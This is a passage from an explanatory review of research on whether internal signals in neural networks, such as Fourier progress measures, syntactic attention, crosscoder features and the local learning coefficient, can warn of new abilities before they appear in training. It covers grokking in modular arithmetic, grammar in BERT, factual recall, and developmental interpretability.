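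So the network builds most of the circuit while its test score shows nothing, and the score jumps only when it gets rid of the memorised answers. The likely reason is weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In effect, training minimises

prediction loss + ½α × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. After memorisation, the prediction loss on the training pairs is already tiny, but the network can still reduce the second term. The Fourier circuit does the job with smaller weights than the memorised list, so training strengthens the circuit and lets the list fade. Until it has faded, both contribute to every answer. They agree on the training pairs, but on other pairs the memorised part adds large scores to wrong answers and drowns out the circuit.

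Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found that test accuracy changes sharply with the relative strength of the two parts, so a gradual change in the weights can produce a sudden change in the answers. Nanda and colleagues also found that accuracy with only the key frequencies left in rose before the full network's accuracy did. In that sense the network could already add before its answers became accurate. The team found no grokking in networks trained without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage needlessly complicated solutions).

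### Would anyone have seen it coming?

Excluded loss began to rise around epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before test loss began its sudden fall around epoch 9,400. An insensitive behavioural test partly explained the lead for induction heads but can't explain this one, because here test loss was flat as well as accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies from the weights of the finished network. Nobody could have calculated these two measures at epoch 5,000, because nobody yet knew which frequencies to keep or delete, and knowing them for one network does not help with the next. In a footnote, they describe a partial solution, which is to calculate excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and take the highest value. This gave broadly similar curves, and an observer could calculate it while a new network was training. But the observer would still need to know that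 networks add using sines and cosines, which Nanda and colleagues learned by taking apart a network that had already grokked. Their analysis took a lot of manual work and applies to one task.

The measures can also be calculated without looking inside the network, because they come from the logits. Anyone with the full output probabilities for all 12,769 pairs would get exactly the same values. Researchers had to look inside the network only to learn which waves to look for. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a task whose correct rule is a checkerboard pattern. Because the researchers already know the rule, they can separate the part of the output that follows it without examining any weights. This works only if they can write down the rule that the network is going to learn.

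The measures also don't show when a network will grok. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but they grokked at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no threshold for restricted or excluded loss at which to expect grokking.

Others have looked for signals that don't depend on the Fourier method. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, regard Fourier measures as too complicated to be practical, and propose the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

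MED = (1/p) × Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖, for i from 0 to p − 1

where p is the modulus, φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and φ(p) = φ(0). They report that this measure and the test loss change almost identically. That is useful for explaining grokking, but a signal that moves together with the test loss gives no warning of it. Their formal definition of a progress measure requires only that one can tell from it whether the phenomenon is occurring, and so drops the idea that it should come first.

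*ILDR* (2026) also questions some older candidates, noting that the overall size of the weights usually shifts at or after the transition and that measures based on the spectrum of the weight matrices tend to give little lead time. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation but dropped sharply only during cleanup.

The curvature of the loss surface looks like a more promising early signal. Experiments summarised in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* measured how sharply the surface curves away from the path that the weights follow during training. In modular arithmetic, this curvature began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation, and eventually increased by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points away from the main path prevented grokking, so the change seems to be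 more than a side effect. However, artificially increasing the curvature did not make grokking happen sooner. Unlike restricted loss, curvature can be measured without knowing how the network adds. For the same reason, it would show that something was about to change, but not what.

### Predictions made in advance

Understanding the mechanism let researchers predict new behaviour, although it didn't give them early warning. Varma and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, started from the idea that a circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for each new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a circuit that has learned the general rule needs no change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Training with weight decay should eventually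 favour the general rule on datasets larger than this and memorisation on smaller ones.

This implies that a network should be able to lose what it has grokked, which nobody had reported as far as Varma and colleagues knew. They took a network with perfect test accuracy and continued to train it on a small subset of the same data. They predicted that it would go back to memorising once the subset was below the critical size, and that the strength of the weight decay would not affect the final accuracy. Both predictions held. Test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero around a sharp threshold, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They called this loss of accuracy "ungrokking" and found it on other tasks as well.

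They also suspected that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits, its accuracy rising late and only to a middling level. The theory allowed this "semi-grokking" but didn't require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, about 12 to 16 per cent of the table. At least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that stopped at 83 per cent accuracy. Six is a small number, but the two circuits are hard to match closely because the general solution's efficiency varies from run to run.

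These are good tests of the explanation because Varma and colleagues stated the results before running the experiments. But they predicted how networks behave at different dataset sizes, and did not use a signal inside a particular run to forecast that it would soon grok. Their theory also leaves the timing open. They list as unsolved why general circuits form slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. They also accept that the explanation is incomplete, since some networks grok without weight decay.

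In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether individual training runs would lead to grokking, to avoid wasting computing time on settings that never would. The training loss of networks that later generalised tended to oscillate early on, so they measured the energy of these oscillations over the first 400 steps, after filtering out the slow downward trend. They then trained networks on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and mapped both the early oscillation energy and the validation accuracy at step 10,000 across these combinations. The two maps looked similar. In one example, validation accuracy did not become perfect until about step 7,000, so a signal at step 400 would come about 6,600 steps earlier.

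The evidence is rather loose, however. A resemblance between two maps gives no threshold or false-alarm rate, and Notsawo and colleagues note that high learning rates can increase oscillations without leading to grokking. They also counted every network that generalised as having grokked, whether or not there was a long delay. The signal would also miss many cases, because most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without such oscillations. This forecast is the longest-range one for grokking, but it came from the training loss, not an internal signal.

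Notsawo and colleagues had a separate rule for the date. Like Aoyama and colleagues with induction heads, they fitted an equation to the training set-up:

t = a × r^(−γ) + b

where t is the step at which validation accuracy reaches 100 per cent, r is the fraction of the table in the training set, and a, b and γ are constants fitted to finished runs. They used it to decide how long to wait before giving up on a network.

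### Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

These findings matter for large models only if those models also grok. Early experiments outside arithmetic produced grokking only under unusual conditions. In *Omnigrok* (2022), networks that classified images or the sentiment of film reviews grokked when their initial weights were much larger than normal, but generalised early with standard initial weights. More training data also shortened the delay before they generalised.

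During pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, the model usually sees each text about once, rather than going over the same examples for a long period. There is also no natural test set for a particular skill, since the model is learning to predict text in general. A claim that a language model groks therefore depends a good deal on how one defines memorising and generalising.

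Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and treated a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation with benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. The model memorised different groups of texts at different times, and scores on related benchmarks rose later, with longer delays for harder material. Li and colleagues call this "local" grokking.

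They then compared the routes that different texts take through the experts by writing each route as a sequence and counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another. This distance fell after memorisation, which suggests that the model had begun to process related texts in similar ways. Its correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four areas, far stronger and more consistent than that of the training loss. Li and colleagues propose the measure as a way to monitor generalisation using only training data and almost no extra computation.

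The study by Li and colleagues is much weaker as evidence of early warning. They calculated the correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the figures can't show whether the routes changed first. That leaves at most ten points per area, and two quantities that each drift steadily in one direction will correlate strongly over so few points even if they are unconnected. The distance is also low at the start of training, when nearly all texts take the same route, so a low distance alone is ambiguous. And because they concentrated on test questions that the model eventually learned to answer reliably, they had little chance to observe a false alarm.

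In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so some of the pattern may come from the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also had no validation set of the kind used in the original grokking experiments. Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute from pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For each pair, they searched the training text for the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". Pairs whose phrase occurred there served as training examples, and the rest as validation examples.

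They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. For five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80 per cent accuracy on phrases that occurred in the training text between 100 and 900 steps before they did so on phrases that did not. Dividing the pairs at random didn't produce the same delays. This effect is far milder than grokking in arithmetic, and only six of the 67 sets of sentence pairs met the conditions for the test. One of those six showed no delay. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier, and a random division does not control for that.

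The internal changes came during or after the delay. For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the model's final-layer activations for the wrong sentence from those for the correct one. The average of these differences generally became better at separating correct sentences from wrong ones during training, but the timing varied between patterns. For irregular past participles, such as "went" and "gone", it separated them early. For one kind of subject–verb agreement, it stayed close to chance even though the models learned the pattern. The number of independent directions that the differences occupied fluctuated during the delay and increased afterwards. Attention from the word being tested to the word that determines its form also increased in a few heads, but the heads differed between patterns, so an observer could not have known in advance which ones to watch. The earliest sign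 that a model was about to generalise came from its behaviour, when it started to get the familiar phrases right.

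## Grammar and factual recall during language-model pretraining

In two studies of language models, an internal structure formed before the skill it supports. One was on grammar in models trained on ordinary text, and the other was on factual recall in models trained on artificial biographies.

### Attention that follows syntax

BERT is a masked language model. It learns to fill in the 15 per cent of tokens that are hidden in a text, using the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models on Wikipedia and a collection of books, starting from three sets of random initial weights, and tracked the models' attention and grammar.

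Linguists can describe a sentence as a tree in which each word depends on another, its parent. In "builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "builds". Chen and colleagues tested whether attention follows these links. For each word, they took the other word with the strongest attention to or from it as an attention head's prediction of the parent. Heads specialise, so they used only the most accurate head for each type of link. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words whose parents these heads predict correctly. It is an internal signal, but calculating it requires sentences that already have grammatical labels.

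They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". They hid each token in turn and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the hidden tokens. The model passes if the correct sentence gets the higher total, and guessing would score 50 per cent. They dated each change to the step t at which the curve f bends upwards most sharply, which is where this quantity is largest:

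[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise in the second part of the drop, so the attention structure appeared less than 10,000 steps before the improvement in grammar. That improvement was still sharp when Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each BLiMP pair instead of marking each pair pass or fail, so the scoring rule doesn't explain why it was sudden.

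Other behaviour improved sooner. When Chen and colleagues trained each checkpoint further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, scores on most tasks jumped at the point in pretraining when the attention structure appeared. The structure therefore preceded the BLiMP improvement but not the model's first visible improvement.

### Suppressing and delaying the structure

To test whether the grammar depends on the attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

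prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

For each related pair, the term counts the strongest attention that any head gives. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results are averages over three runs:

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
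| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

When the attention was suppressed throughout training, the attachment score did not jump and grammar scores showed no clear upturn. The models still scored well above chance on grammar, so they must have learned some of it another way. The penalty may also disrupt anything else the model does with the same attention.

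The experiments on timing are better evidence. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure only briefly, it appeared sooner once they lifted the penalty. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and eventually prevented the jump. However they changed the structure's timing, the upturn in grammar came after it. The small improvement in loss from 3,000 steps of suppression had disappeared by step 300,000.

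The level of the attachment score is much less informative than its jump. Rewarding the attention did not clearly improve grammar and made the loss much worse. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between attachment score and BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained from different initial weights, so comparing the scores of two finished models would not have shown which had the better grammar.

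Researchers also had to be looking for grammar to notice the order of events. Chen and colleagues knew what to measure because others had already found syntactic attention heads in fully trained BERT models. They also estimated how many independent directions the model's activations vary in. This number fell steeply just before the syntactic structure appeared, then rose until the model's grammar improved. The estimate needs no labelled sentences, but on its own it would only have shown that something was changing.

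Outsiders could not have seen the order either, because the public BERT checkpoints are too far apart. Naomi Saphra, one of Chen's co-authors, says in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints.

The loss began to drop at the same time as attention changed, so a developer watching only the loss would have had just as much notice, but could not have told which skill was coming. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, the loss still dropped sharply, at around step 6,000, but no clear improvement in grammar followed, so the drop would have been a false alarm about grammar. They link this earlier drop to better use of distant context.

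### Recall circuits that form on a plateau

The loss is even less helpful for factual recall, at least in the experiments that Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues report in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current location. A program turned these into short biographies by choosing a sentence template for each attribute, filling it in and shuffling the sentences. They then trained an 8-layer transformer with 44 million non-embedding parameters to predict the text.

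For each person, they reserved some templates for testing. The model therefore had to recall the fact itself, not a sentence it had seen. They measured the loss only on the words that state an attribute and compared it with the loss of an ideal model that knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals:

baseline = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of people with the value v. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, the baseline for birthplace would be log 100, or about 4.6. A model can do better than this only by knowing something about particular people.

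The loss fell quickly to the baseline, stayed there for a long time, and then fell again as the model learned individual facts. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The same three phases appeared when the learning rate, batch size or model size was changed.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to an unfinished recall circuit. Earlier research suggests that recall works in three steps. Attention first gathers the parts of a name at its last token, the MLP layers then look up stored facts about that person, and late attention carries the relevant fact to where the model must state it. Without this last step, the corrections from a wrong answer spread over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name, so the model stores facts very slowly.

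To test this explanation, they trained a reference model and saved its checkpoints. Then they trained new models from scratch, replacing their attention patterns throughout training with those from one of the checkpoints. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed it entirely. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the reference model was then attending to the type of attribute and neglecting the name.

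This is strong evidence that useful attention develops while performance is flat. It doesn't by itself identify the circuit, so Zucchet and colleagues also measured how much attention the name receives when the model is about to state a fact. That attention rose throughout the plateau. The part of the circuit that gathers the name had formed much earlier, within a few hundred steps, so it would have been a poor guide to when recall would begin.

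Their explanation also led to a correct prediction about training data. A circuit that reads names should work for new people too, so a model could form it sooner if training began with a small group of people who appeared often. Training on a subset first and the whole population later increased how much the model could recall at the end, especially when the population was large.

As soon as the models began to learn facts about people in the training set, they began to give confident, wrong answers about people they had never seen. Attention to names would have risen before both changes, but an observer would have found the wrong answers only by thinking to test unfamiliar names.

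Someone monitoring the run could have calculated attention to names at every checkpoint, but only if they were already looking for factual recall. The transplant experiment requires less knowledge of the mechanism, but it needs a new training run for every checkpoint tested. The phases also appeared in networks that use recurrence instead of attention, which have no attention patterns to monitor.

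The sharp drop in attribute loss gave no advance warning of the new ability, because the drop was the ability appearing. Population size would have better predicted when this happened, much as batch size and context length did for induction heads. In ordinary pretraining, nobody has a comparable count of facts, and the average loss combines thousands of skills. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that similar plateaus occur there, but their experiments don't test this.

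### Following features without naming a skill

Both studies began with a known skill and looked for its machinery. A crosscoder begins with the activations. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern, such as plural nouns. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once. For a piece of text x and a checkpoint t, the crosscoder approximates the activations as

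a(t, x) ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) × dᵢ(t) + b(t)

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i responds to the text, and is the same for all checkpoints. The vector dᵢ(t) is that feature's direction at checkpoint t, and b(t) is a constant. Training penalises the crosscoder for using many features or long vectors, so dᵢ(t) shrinks almost to nothing at checkpoints where the feature does not help. The length of dᵢ(t) therefore shows when the feature forms and how strong it becomes.

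Ge and colleagues applied this to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present at random initialisation, but most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 sampled features whose complexity another language model had rated. Features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in Pythia at around step 1,000, so a feature in one layer can appear at a very different time from the mechanism it seems to belong to.

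To connect features with test scores, Ge and colleagues used three simple tasks, including subject–verb agreement in phrases like "The teachers near the desk are". They compared each sentence with a version in which the subject had the other number, and estimated each feature's contribution as

[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ

where x′ is the altered sentence and m is the model's preference for the right verb. Features for plural nouns formed first, and features marking the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" came later. Removing a few dozen of the highest-ranked features disrupted performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few dozen largely restored it.

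The features therefore contribute to the scores, but this doesn't establish that they formed first. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured when subject-verb agreement emerged in Pythia models of other sizes. At step 512, every model chose the singular verb whatever the subject, and scored below 2 per cent on a test that required both the singular and the plural to be right. By step 2,000, the median score of ten 410-million-parameter models was 96.9 per cent. Most features begin to form in the same interval, so it isn't clear that they appear before the skill does.

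Crosscoders come closer than the other methods to detecting abilities that nobody has named, because researchers can collect the features first and interpret them later. But Ge and colleagues chose the test tasks and ranked features by their average contribution over all the checkpoints, including the last. A developer could train a crosscoder on the checkpoints available partway through training, but the features it found might well change as the developer added later checkpoints.

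*Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example of this sensitivity, using the weights that turn a model's final activations into token scores. In one crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24.1 per cent of features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted another crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02 per cent. Ignoring those checkpoints in the original crosscoder gave a share of 25.4 per cent, so the difference came from refitting. The random initial weights may also matter. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that sparse autoencoders, the family of methods that includes crosscoders, can learn different features when their initial weights differ.

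### Internal changes with no new skill

A warning system triggered by any large internal change would also raise false alarms when no new skill was coming. After step 2,000, scores on subject-verb agreement in Yao and colleagues' models were fairly stable, with the median slipping to 91.7 per cent by the end of training, but the circuit kept changing. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer at first carried the subject's number to the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important. None of the 11 models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training, and most came to rely on fewer neurons.

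*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar pattern for features. Even after accuracy had levelled off, some changed from detecting particular word endings to detecting whole grammatical categories. Such changes might improve the model in ways the tests missed, but treating them as warnings of a new grammatical skill would produce false alarms.

### Breakthroughs that the loss curve hides

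The loss in Ge and colleagues' models fell fastest before most features had begun to form, while the models were mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. A steep drop in loss can therefore come from learning simple statistics, and a more interesting change can happen without visibly affecting the loss curve.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for changes of the second kind without choosing a skill in advance. They split each change in the loss on a single example among many directions in the space of weights. To a first approximation, the part that belongs to a direction b is

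(gradient along b) × (movement of the weights along b)

and they added a correction for curvature. They then grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction, since these examples might depend on the same skill.

In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the positions of the digits. Grouping them by the split-up losses also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. The method found interpretable groups in an English language model too, though someone still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose their directions using checkpoints from the whole run and discarded any direction along which the loss had not fallen by the end. In this form, the method can find a breakthrough only after training is over.

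## Stages of training read from the loss landscape

Most of the studies described so far began with an ability that somebody had already named. In developmental interpretability, researchers first look for moments in training when a model seems to reorganise itself, divide the run into stages at those moments, and then ask what changed. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed the approach and named it after developmental biology, which explains a finished organism by the steps of its growth.

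This approach comes closest to fulfilling the 2021 hope of detecting an ability nobody foresaw. The main measurement uses only the model's weights and ordinary training data, so it needs no test of the ability, no labelled examples and no theory of the mechanism. If an unforeseen ability depended on a large enough internal change, the measurement could in principle detect that change.

### What its proponents want from it

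*Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) sets out the aim of building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of capabilities, especially dangerous ones. In the modest version of the longer agenda by Hoogland and colleagues, the tools find when a structural change happens and which weights it involves, so that evaluators know when and where to look. In the ambitious version, developers step in to stop a dangerous ability from forming, or abandon the run. Preventing an ability requires a signal that comes before it, but the modest version could be useful with no lead time because it would still help evaluators choose which checkpoints to test.

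Both versions assume that enough of a network's important structure forms in phase changes. The agenda lists several ways this could fail. Most structures might form gradually, or phase changes might be too frequent to sort through. Each change might also involve most of the network, making it no easier to study than the finished model. A commenter on the post, johnswentworth, argued that sudden changes deserve the attention anyway, because people watching from outside can extrapolate gradual ones.

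In a later talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) presented the work as having a broader purpose, as a theory of how training data shapes a model's internal structure and its behaviour in new situations. Hoogland compared AI with early steam engines, saying that engineers needed a scientific theory to make those engines safe.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, deals with statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. The loss is like a landscape, with a height for every setting of the weights. A trained network lies somewhere low in this landscape, and the theory concerns how much of the space around it is at nearly the same height.

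Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the current loss by at most ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does this volume, and if we ignore logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so the data determine the weight less precisely. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

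If the data fix each of d weights as firmly as in the w² example, λ is d/2, but redundancy lowers it. With two weights and a loss of (u − v)², raising both by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so together they contribute only 1/2. The LLC is therefore a kind of weighted count of the directions in which the weights can't move freely, whereas effective rank counts the directions that a model's activations occupy. Researchers treat a high LLC as a sign of a complex solution. Ordinary curvature measures can't distinguish the w⁴ valley from a weight that does nothing, because the curvature at the minimum is zero in both cases.

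The theory also gives a reason to expect stages. In Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of the weights in the light of the data, the favoured region is the one with the lowest free energy, approximately

F = n × L + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss in that region. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but an LLC that is 10 higher. B wins once 0.01 × n is greater than 10 × log n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. Below that number the simpler solution is favoured, and above it the favourite switches abruptly to the more accurate one.

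However, this switch happens in an idealised form of inference as the amount of data grows, whereas real training moves a single set of weights by gradient steps. The agenda conjectures that most of the sudden changes seen in training are switches of this kind, but describes the exact relationship as unknown. Vanessa Kosoy, who later reviewed the post favourably, called the link between Bayesian inference and gradient training one of the theory's two key missing pieces.

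### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers usually estimate the LLC by sampling, as described in Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They load a checkpoint with weights w* and let the weights wander. Each step follows the gradient on a batch of examples, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w*. Over many steps, the sampler should visit a setting w with probability proportional to

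exp(−nβ × L(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²)

Here β controls how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss, and γ controls how close it stays to the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ = nβ × (average loss at the settings visited − loss at w*)

In a wide valley, the sampler can easily reach other points with low loss, so the average loss rises only a little and the estimate is small. When γ is close to zero, the average of w² is 1/(2nβ) and the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct answers for the two examples above.

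Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network mid-training is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues apply the formula throughout training anyway, and report stable estimates when γ is large enough. Although the formula is built from losses, the LLC is an internal signal because calculating it requires altering the model's weights.

The method can take a lot of compute. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use three separate samplers of 700 steps for each estimate, or 2,100 steps in all. Their standard run has 1,000 checkpoints, so measuring every one takes about 2.1 million sampling steps, while training the network takes about 900,000 steps. Measuring fewer checkpoints takes less compute but dates changes less precisely. The absolute values also depend on the sampler's settings,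 so Cullen and colleagues keep these fixed and compare only estimates made the same way.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC in two models. One was a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, the type in which Olsson and colleagues had studied induction heads. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, did linear regression in context. Each of its inputs listed pairs of x and y generated by a hidden rule,

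y = t · x + noise

and the vector t was new each time. To predict the next y well, the model had to infer t from the earlier pairs.

To find stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues lightly smoothed the curve of the local learning coefficient (LLC) and looked for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. This gave five stages for each model, and runs from other random initial weights produced similar divisions. They then searched each stage for changes in behaviour and structure.

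| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 to 900 | Learned which tokens tend to follow which |
| Language | 900 to 6,500 | Began to use word position; learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed; in-context learning appeared |
| Language | after 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
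| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learned to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 40,000 to 320,000 (two stages) | Became worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last layers shrank to zero |
| Regression | after 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

During the regression model's third and fourth stages, performance on typical inputs kept improving, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed that the model was losing its ability to learn in context from inputs larger than those it usually saw. The LLC fell by a large amount during these stages. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that part of the fall came from the shrinking weights, which left the outputs insensitive to many parameters. Standard curvature statistics did not show clear stage boundaries in this model.

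The induction stage is a less impressive discovery because Olsson and colleagues had already seen a bump in the loss at the corresponding point in similar models. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries without naming an ability, but they knew what to look for when explaining them and used measures designed for each setting, including the established scores for previous-token and induction heads. A developer whose model had learned something unfamiliar would have a boundary but no such measures to explain it.

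The table also gives some idea of how the method might work as an alarm. In the regression model's third and fourth stages, the LLC changed a lot, but the model gained no new ability. Anyone using the LLC to detect new abilities would have counted this as a false alarm, though the loss of robustness was worth knowing about. Nobody can say whether the researchers' measures missed something important in the last stage of either run. The method is also likely to miss some new abilities, possibly including narrow but dangerous ones, since Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the curve.

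### Whether the curve moves first

The LLC of the language model began to fall at around step 6,500, and in-context learning appeared in the stage that began at around step 8,500. That is an apparent lead of about 2,000 steps, but nobody had specified in advance what change in the LLC would count as a warning. A plateau can also be recognised only after the curve has left it, and the smoothing used later checkpoints. It is also unclear why the LLC fell at that point, though Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible.

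An even earlier sign appeared in the second stage. The heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to read from and write to the same part of the model's activations before their attention patterns or the model's outputs measurably changed. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen which ones later formed the mechanism.

A reader of the 2023 agenda asked whether one could look at a network and see what it was going to grok. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the agenda, replied that training and test performance are lagging indicators of a transition. In his group's limited experience with toy models, he said, the learning coefficient had shown earlier that a transition was under way. He did not know whether that would be early enough to catch a structure as it started to form.

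Cullen and colleagues have since tracked the LLC through grokking. They trained two-layer networks with a squaring activation function to add numbers modulo 53, starting from 100 sets of random initial weights. The networks quickly memorised the training pairs. The LLC then rose to a peak and declined while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed, and its curve closely resembled the validation loss. Because the LLC was estimated from training data alone, it could be a useful substitute for validation loss when nobody has a test set, as with an unforeseen ability.

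That result shows that the LLC tracks grokking, but not that it predicts it. Cullen and colleagues report that the LLC peaked before the transition, but they set no threshold for an alarm and give no lead times or false-alarm rate. The average curvature of the loss, a simpler quantity, rose and fell with the LLC until the end of the transition. After accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the curvature rose. Another curvature measure had already given some lead in modular arithmetic, so a more elaborate measure of the landscape does not necessarily give an earlier signal.

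The theory doesn't predict when a transition will occur. Cullen and colleagues use it to determine which of two solutions with a similar training loss is statistically preferable. They treat when training will move from one to the other as a separate question, which they study only by experiment. Barez and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 survey that researchers have mostly matched changes in the LLC to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

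Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral indicators explicitly for early warning, calculated from the eigenvalues of a matrix. One is called 2-RDM heat capacity, after the physical quantity that peaks at many phase transitions. According to Howe, they applied the indicators to transitions in four settings, a broader range than the LLC studies cover, but gave no lead times or false-alarm rates and did not compare the indicators with simpler signals. Howe's own spectral indicator, which needed no labels, looked promising at first but then failed a confirmation test, which is a reason for caution.

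### Single heads and larger models

An LLC for the whole model can show that something changed, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the LLC of one attention head at a time in a two-layer language model, varying that head's weights and holding the rest fixed. They could also calculate it on one kind of text, such as code, to see what a head specialised in.

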